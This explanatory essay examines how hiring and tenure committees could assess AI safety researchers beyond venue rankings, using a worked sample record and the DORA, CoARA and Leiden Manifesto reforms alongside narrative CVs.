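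Candidates need to know how they will be judged before they plan their work. *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (Harlev, 2026), a doctoral student's appeal to mathematicians, asks committees to state in this year's job advertisements which activities they expect to remain valuable as AI improves, and then to reward those activities. This matters for safety researchers too, because a student who spends two years on one careful study takes a serious risk without knowing whether the committee will count papers.

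### Choosing three papers from the sample record

If all ten of the sample professor's papers predate July 2026, the theory faculty's proposal would leave them all in the file. Under a general limit of three, the best selection would probably be papers 7, 1 and 4.

| Paper | Reason to choose it | What a venue list would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 (NeurIPS workshop) | 150 citations, the most of the ten | Nothing |
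| 1 (NeurIPS) | 120 citations and full refereeing | A top grade almost everywhere |
| 4 (FAccT) | Only three authors, and a different community of readers | No grade from ICORE or the CCF |

These three papers have 310 of the professor's 499 citations. For a tenure case with five works, the professor could add papers 2 and 5. For a first job, the CRA's limit of two would leave papers 7 and 1. If the professor chose by venue alone, the three papers would instead be 1, 2 and 3, which are all A* on ICORE's scale but have 225 citations in total.

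Paper 7 can count because the 2015 rule concerns the contribution and sets no condition on the venue. The light review it received matters less if the committee or an outside expert checks the work again, and its citations are a reason to do so. Some universities might read "publication" as archival publication, so the professor should ask before giving one of the three places to a workshop paper.

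The professor also has to guess whether the committee will read the papers. If it only looks up the venues, this selection shows it just one of the three A* papers on the record, so choosing papers 7, 1 and 2 would be safer.

Suppose paper 7 introduces a test of whether language models deceive their users. The committee would need to judge whether the test distinguishes deception from ordinary mistakes and whether small changes in wording alter the results. It would also want to know whether the finding holds for current models. If it doesn't, the paper might still matter if later researchers built better tests from it. Someone should check a sample of the 150 citing papers to see how many use the test rather than only mention it.

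The committee also has to find out what the professor did, because the paper has six authors. It could ask which idea was theirs, which experiments failed and what they would now do differently. Someone who had only put their name on the paper would struggle to say which experiments failed. But a well-prepared candidate could learn to explain work that an AI system or a co-author did, so a good interview shows that the candidate understands the work, not that they did it.

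The FAccT paper requires a different reader because, if it makes claims about law or how people respond to a system, a machine learning professor may be able to check little more than the statistics.

### The time it takes to read

Suppose a department gets 300 applications with three papers each. At an hour per paper, reading them all takes 900 hours, or 90 hours for each member of a ten-person committee, which nobody will do. If the committee first cuts the field to 30 applicants, the reading falls to nine hours each, but the quickest way to make that cut is by publication list.

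The CRA's smaller limit for hiring makes it more realistic to read papers in the first round of screening. Spending fifteen minutes on one paper from each of the 300 applicants would take 75 hours, or seven and a half per committee member. Fifteen minutes is too short to check a proof or an experiment, but a reader might notice that a workshop paper deserves a second look.

The objection is weak for tenure decisions, because a committee considers one person, reading five papers takes a few days at most, and the decision may last for decades. Reading five papers instead of counting all of them also saves more time as records get longer. According to Amato and colleagues, a third of new assistant professors had held a postdoctoral post by 2024, up from 15% in 2018, so many candidates now have several more years of papers to count.

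### Missing expertise and the return of reputation

A department hiring its first safety researcher may have nobody who can judge the chosen papers, in which case it usually relies on outside letters. *External Letters Done Right* (Johnson, 2026) advises letter writers to explain a field's customs, including what counts as influence, what the order of authors means and why a venue matters. In a good letter about the sample professor, the writer could explain how researchers have used paper 7, which would be more useful to the committee than its citation count.

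The same letter could lead a committee back to judging work by its venue. If an expert writes that SaTML is the best conference in the area, a committee that can't follow the paper may just count it as a SaTML paper. That is fairer than giving the paper no credit, but the committee is still relying on the venue's name. In a small field, accepting letters from industry widens the choice of experts, though a company researcher may have a stake in work that favours or criticises a competitor's models.

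Evaluators could also fall back on the reputation of the candidate's university or supervisor. *AI时代的劳动力市场，还能正常运转吗？* (冷眸, 2026) summarises a hiring model by four researchers at Stanford and Cornell, in which AI makes applications easier to write and less informative, so employers rely more on experience. Suitable applicants without experience lose the most, because nothing else in their applications can show what they can do. This is a theoretical result about labour markets in general, with no data on professors. But if papers become less informative in the same way, an unknown safety researcher will probably find it harder to compete with the student of a famous one.

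A possible remedy, based on the same model, is to add a quick assessment before the more time-consuming one. A department could hold a 20-minute video call with each of 60 applicants to discuss one of their papers, which would take 20 hours, not counting preparation. That is more work than checking a ranking, but it gives applicants without a famous supervisor a chance to show what they know.

Limiting the number of papers doesn't remove the advantage of large groups either. Suppose each paper has a 5% chance of being outstanding. Someone with ten papers has a 40% chance of having at least one outstanding paper, and someone with 40 papers has an 87% chance. Huiberts is right that a fourth paper doesn't help once the candidate has chosen three, but a candidate who writes more papers has more to choose from. AI tools make the extra papers easier to write, so committees that adopt the limit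 will also need to ask candidates about the papers they chose.

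## The San Francisco declaration (DORA) and the agreements that followed

Thousands of universities, funders and researchers have publicly promised to stop judging papers by the journals they appear in. If the promise also covers conferences, a committee that keeps it shouldn't think less of the sample professor's FAccT paper because CSRankings and ICORE leave the conference out. The promise is more than a decade old, but there is little evidence that it has changed who gets hired or promoted.

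### The 2012 declaration

A group of journal editors and publishers met in San Francisco on 16 December 2012, during the annual meeting of the American Society for Cell Biology. Their recommendations came out in 2013 as the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, or DORA. The group objected mainly to the journal impact factor, which is roughly the average number of citations each of a journal's papers from the previous two years receives in a year.

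According to DORA's *San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment*, the impact factor began as a tool to help librarians choose journals. It is a poor guide to a single paper, because citations within a journal are very unevenly distributed. Typical values also differ between fields, and editors can manipulate them. Signatories therefore agree not to use journal-based metrics "as a surrogate measure of the quality of individual research articles", to assess a scientist's contributions, or in decisions on hiring, promotion and funding.

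The other 17 recommendations are for particular groups. Universities and funders should publish their criteria, consider datasets and software as well as papers, and tell people, especially those early in their careers, that a paper's content matters much more than its journal. Publishers should stop advertising impact factors, or at least show them beside other measures. They should also encourage authors to state who did what.

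By November 2022, 22,311 individuals and organisations in 159 countries had signed DORA, according to *Exploring the merits of research performance measures*. DORA (2019) describes the declaration as "not a legal document or a holy text" and its recommendations as mostly suggestions.

### Whether the rule covers conferences

DORA's central rule names only journals, so read literally it might protect authors at OOPSLA, which publishes its papers in a journal, but not authors at NeurIPS. That distinction would make little sense, because the reasons for the rule apply equally to conferences. For example, ICORE grades both NeurIPS and ICLR A*, although the sample professor's NeurIPS paper has 120 citations and the ICLR paper has 45.

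Britain's national assessment of university research, the Research Excellence Framework, has already extended the rule to conference rankings. *Can REF output quality scores be assigned by AI?* (2022) quotes advice that encourages panel members to challenge inappropriate reliance on impact factors "or conference rankings". The wording closely follows a DORA recommendation that mentions only impact factors, so whoever wrote the advice presumably added conference rankings on purpose.

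The same paper argues that DORA doesn't explicitly stop a panel from using journal metrics as one part of a decision. On this reading, a committee may consider the venue as long as it doesn't do so instead of assessing the paper itself. This is hard to accept because the declaration's introduction refers to a need to eliminate these metrics from appointment and promotion considerations.

One of DORA's less famous recommendations is broader than its central rule. Under it, researchers on hiring, tenure and promotion committees agree to judge scientific content "rather than publication metrics", with no mention of journals. A professor's adjusted count on CSRankings is surely a publication metric, so a signatory who ranks two candidates by their adjusted counts goes against DORA. A department can still put its CSRankings position on its website without going against DORA. Likewise, ICORE's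 grades conflict with DORA only when a committee uses them to judge a paper or a person.

### Guidance on citations and the h-index

People often asked DORA about other indicators, and it eventually answered in *Guidance on the responsible use of quantitative indicators in research assessment* (2024). DORA advises evaluators to have a good reason for using an indicator, publish their rules, check that the indicator measures the quality they care about, and allow for its limits and for bias. It deliberately avoided simply telling them to use or not use a given indicator.

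A university may therefore still use the h-index, but it should be able to explain what the index measures about a person and how it accounts for career stage, career breaks and field. Citations can take years to become a reliable signal, so DORA considers them unsuitable for judging recent work. This rules out many of the ways a committee might want to use them in an assistant professor's third-year review.

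The guidance is stricter about field-normalised scores, recommending the best-known version only for large collections, typically thousands of papers. In a small collection, one paper can change the result. The sample record's ten papers average 50 citations, but without paper 7, the heavily cited workshop paper, the average falls to 39. If the field's average were 45, whether the professor scored above or below it would depend on that one paper.

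### The Leiden Manifesto and CoARA

In 2015, specialists in research metrics published the Leiden Manifesto, ten principles for using numbers in evaluation. They worried that evaluators had begun to rely on data instead of judgement (Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues, 2025, *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*). One principle is to account for differences between fields in how people publish and cite, which would protect computer scientists from being judged by a count of journal articles.

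The European Agreement on Reforming Research Assessment, from July 2022, requires more of its signatories than DORA does. They make ten commitments. The four core ones are to recognise many kinds of contribution, to base evaluation mainly on qualitative judgement with peer review at its centre, to abandon inappropriate uses of publication metrics, and to avoid using rankings of research organisations when assessing researchers.

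The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) oversees the agreement. *Launch of a new tool to track CoARA signatories* (2026) reports that over 800 organisations had signed by January 2026. *CoARA by numbers* reports that 450 of 3,439 European higher education institutions (13%) had signed by August 2025. The share was 52% among the research-intensive universities in the Leiden Ranking, where a safety researcher is more likely to work.

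CoARA's *The Commitments* gives examples of inappropriate uses of metrics, including relying only on counts of papers or citations to assess quality. It also deals with rankings more directly than DORA does. It says that ranking criteria should not "trickle down" to the evaluation of individuals, and that universities should be careful about advertising their positions. CoARA mainly has commercial university rankings in mind, and CSRankings is not one of them. But the promotion case that Guzdial described, in which someone praised a candidate for publishing at conferences CSRankings counts, is a clear example of criteria trickling down.

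| Measure used to judge a professor | DORA, 2012 | DORA, 2024 | CoARA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Journal impact factor | Do not use | A poor predictor for individual papers | Not as a proxy for quality |
| ICORE or CCF grade of a paper's conference | Not named, but the same reasons apply | Not named | Not named, but hard to justify as a proxy for quality |
| CSRankings adjusted count | Not named, but committee members should put content before publication metrics | Not named | Not as the only evidence |
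| h-index | As for the adjusted count | Only with an explanation | Not as a proxy for quality |

Signatories agree to produce an action plan within a year. According to CoARA's *Action Plans*, they have full freedom over its contents. Universities usually sign as a whole, so one plan covers computer science along with departments such as history and chemistry, and it may never mention conferences.

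Computing's own organisations could fill that gap. In *Open science and research assessment*, Paradinas and Romary (2023) urged the informatics community to express its needs. They also described a computer science pilot in the EU project GraspOS, with the French institute Inria, the University of Bologna and the Athena research centre. Informatics Europe says its revised evaluation report aligns with CoARA's agreement. But an evaluator who followed the 2024 draft's advice to consult CSRankings, and used it to judge a candidate, would be applying a ranking's criteria to an individual researcher.

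### What changes after a university signs

Nobody seems to have compared universities' promotion criteria before and after they signed DORA or joined CoARA. *Use of the Journal Impact Factor in academic review, promotion, and tenure* came close by examining promotion documents in the United States and Canada. It found that 40% of research-intensive institutions mentioned the impact factor, as ASCB's *Evolving DORA* reports. But it notes that none of the institutions in its sample had signed DORA, so this figure can only serve as a baseline.

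Lim and colleagues conducted the broadest survey of written promotion criteria. Between 2016 and 2023 they collected 532 policies on promotion to full professor, from 190 academic institutions and 58 government agencies in 121 countries. They recorded which criteria each policy mentioned and weighted the results by the number of researchers in each country.

| Criterion | Share of policies |
| --- | --- |
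| Any quantitative measure of research output | 92% |
| Any qualitative measure of research output | 77% |
| Number of publications | 61% |
| Citations | 27% |

So counting was still common, though far from universal, up to a decade after DORA. Policies covering 11% of candidates warned against misusing such numbers. The study can't show how much weight a committee gives each criterion. It also can't show what difference signing DORA made, because it sorted policies by region, income, discipline and career track.

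Smaller studies also found that counting persists in research assessment. Pontika, Klebel and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of research quality, quantity, openness and responsibility*, found that problematic kinds of quantification still dominated promotion policies in seven countries. Their sample was 145 policies from 107 institutions, according to OpenAIRE's *Research assessment must reform to recognise open and responsible research practices*. In biomedicine, a study of 92 institutions found more emphasis on traditional criteria than on newer ones, according to DORA's summary, *Academic criteria for promotion and tenure in biomedical sciences faculties* (2020).

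Lim and colleagues have published their data, so someone could add each institution's signing date and current policy. Comparing signatories with non-signatories at a single point in time would be misleading, because research-intensive universities are more likely to sign and may have had different policies all along. Suppose the share of signatories that count papers fell from 60% to 45%, while the share of non-signatories that do so fell from 65% to 55%. Signing would then explain at most 5 points of the 15-point drop among signatories, since the other 10 points would probably have happened anyway.

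Some universities have changed their rules. Tampere University in Finland, formed in 2019 by a merger that included a university of technology, used the merger to redesign its policies on hiring, promotion and tenure. Queensland University of Technology is applying DORA's principles in all its faculties under a plan that runs from 2021 to 2027. DORA presents both as examples to follow. These accounts are good evidence that policies changed, but it would take a comparison of actual decisions to show whether different people now get promoted.

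National rules can also work against an institution's reforms. Even if Tampere stops judging its computer scientists by venue, part of its state funding still depends on the levels of the venues where they publish. Lim and colleagues found that in the Global North, 89% of institutional policies included qualitative criteria for research, but only 34% of national policies did.

A new evaluation procedure may also reduce the role of venues without giving more weight to the research. ÉTS, an engineering school in Montreal, started a research chair programme that bases 40% of the evaluation on resilience and 30% on excellence, according to University Affairs' *The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment is gaining ground in Canada*. A safety researcher who has written a brilliant workshop paper but has faced little adversity might do worse there than under a citation count.

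### Narrative CVs

The most popular practical reform is the narrative CV, in which researchers describe their contributions in prose instead of only listing papers and grants. Vinkenburg and Thomson (2023) write in *The narrative turn* that academic CVs were more narrative until the 1980s. Funders have led the return to this format, and universities are considering it for hiring and promotion. *What goes in a funder’s Narrative CV?* lists the Dutch Research Council, the Swiss National Science Foundation and UK Research and Innovation among the early adopters.

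The evidence on how well narrative CVs work is mostly opinion. Participants at a 2023 workshop thought the format helped evaluators understand a candidate and gave legitimacy to work that had gone unrecognised. They also expected more buzzwords and thought reviewers would find applicants harder to compare. *Are Narrative CVs contributing towards shifting research culture?*, the workshop report, calls for empirical research on these points. The European Union also appears to consider the question open, since it is seeking lessons from narrative CV pilots through a research call listed by CORDIS.

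The format appeals to safety researchers mainly because it has room for an explanation. Suppose again that paper 7 introduces a test of whether language models deceive their users. The professor could write, "Our pioneering work has transformed how the field thinks about deception," or "I designed the test and wrote the scoring code, and two other groups have since used it on newer models." A committee member who knows nothing about AI safety can check most of the second version in an afternoon.

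### Self-promotion, outsiders and broken promises

Critics of narrative CVs worry that people will exaggerate their contributions and get away with it. Hosseini, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI can and should accelerate research evaluation reform*, support reform but concede that narratives favour people trained in self-promotional prose. A mathematician who thinks in proofs, or someone writing in a second language, may lose to a more fluent colleague. AI tools can now help these researchers write fluently, but they also let anyone make a modest contribution sound grand.

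Hosseini and colleagues propose asking candidates to explain how others can verify their claims, and giving more weight to letters from people the candidates mentored or worked with. They admit that AI can write those letters too. They ultimately want evaluators to read the work closely, much as the CRA does with its rule of a few chosen papers. I think they are right, but this means the value of a narrative CV depends on how carefully evaluators then read the work.

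A related objection is that metrics protect outsiders, who may have no famous supervisor to recommend them. Hosseini and colleagues accept that metrics may, in theory, remove some of the biases in personal judgement. But DORA points out that prominent researchers attract more citations for similar work, and that citation patterns disadvantage women.

This reply works better against citations than against venues. Conferences that hide authors' names from referees give unknown researchers some protection against favoritism toward well-known ones, and citation counts don't. Yet DORA's central rule targets venues, and its guidance on citations is more permissive. A computing committee could reasonably keep some of this protection by treating acceptance as evidence that several referees found the paper sound, then reading the paper to judge its quality.

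AI may weaken the case for judging researchers by paper counts. Hosseini and colleagues argue that it speeds up writing and computing far more than fieldwork or mentoring, so paper counts will increasingly reward people whose work AI speeds up most. Comparing people within one field doesn't solve this. In AI safety, someone who runs automated tests on models could soon publish several papers in the time a colleague needs for one study of how people respond to a deceptive chatbot.

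The last objection is that institutions sign and carry on as before. In 2019 ETH Zurich, a DORA signatory, apologised after its chemical engineering institute advertised a postdoc job that required a paper in a journal such as *Nature* or *Science* (Times Higher Education, *ETH apologises for postdoc job advert demanding ‘Nature paper’*, 2019). The creator of the CoARA dashboard warns that a signature doesn't show how seriously an organisation takes the agreement.

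A kinder reading of the ETH case is that the university apologised because its signature gave critics a standard to hold it to. They could have been ignored by a university that had promised nothing. But critics can hold a university to its promise only when the breach is public. If a committee member privately looks up SaTML on CSRankings, doesn't find it and moves on to the next candidate, critics have no advertisement to object to.

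### The sample professor under a reformed procedure

If a department follows DORA faithfully and asks for a narrative CV with a few chosen papers, paper 7 no longer gets an automatic zero, but papers 1, 2 and 3 also lose the automatic credit they get for appearing at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The professor therefore risks losing the strongest part of a conventional file if the readers are careless, though good readers might value paper 7 more than all three.

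A safety researcher whose best work is all at SaTML and in workshops has much less to lose when evaluators read papers instead of counting venues. A venue count would give that researcher almost no credit, so they would be better off even if the evaluator were a mediocre reader.

Local rules determine whether a committee would accept paper 7 at all. DORA calls for universities to consider all research outputs, though its recommendations concentrate on peer-reviewed articles. Many written policies are narrower. Figures published by DORA (2019) show that preprints appeared in the promotion documents of only 5–23% of institutions, depending on their type, compared with 36–65% for software. The documents often made clear that such outputs counted for less than traditional ones. If paper 7 comes with a usable test, the professor may do better to present the software as the contribution and the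 paper as its description.

CoARA's signatories commit money and staff time to reforming how research is assessed, including training for assessors. That training won't prepare them to follow a theorem about misalignment, so a department without a safety researcher would still need an outside expert to evaluate such work.

None of the studies of promotion policies covers safety researchers, and none tracks candidates through a reformed procedure. Under the rules, someone with strong workshop papers would plausibly do better, especially if they have few papers at recognised conferences, but any prediction about a particular case would be a guess. Since a signature doesn't show how a committee behaves, the sample professor should probably explain paper 7 in the narrative and still name NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in the publication list.
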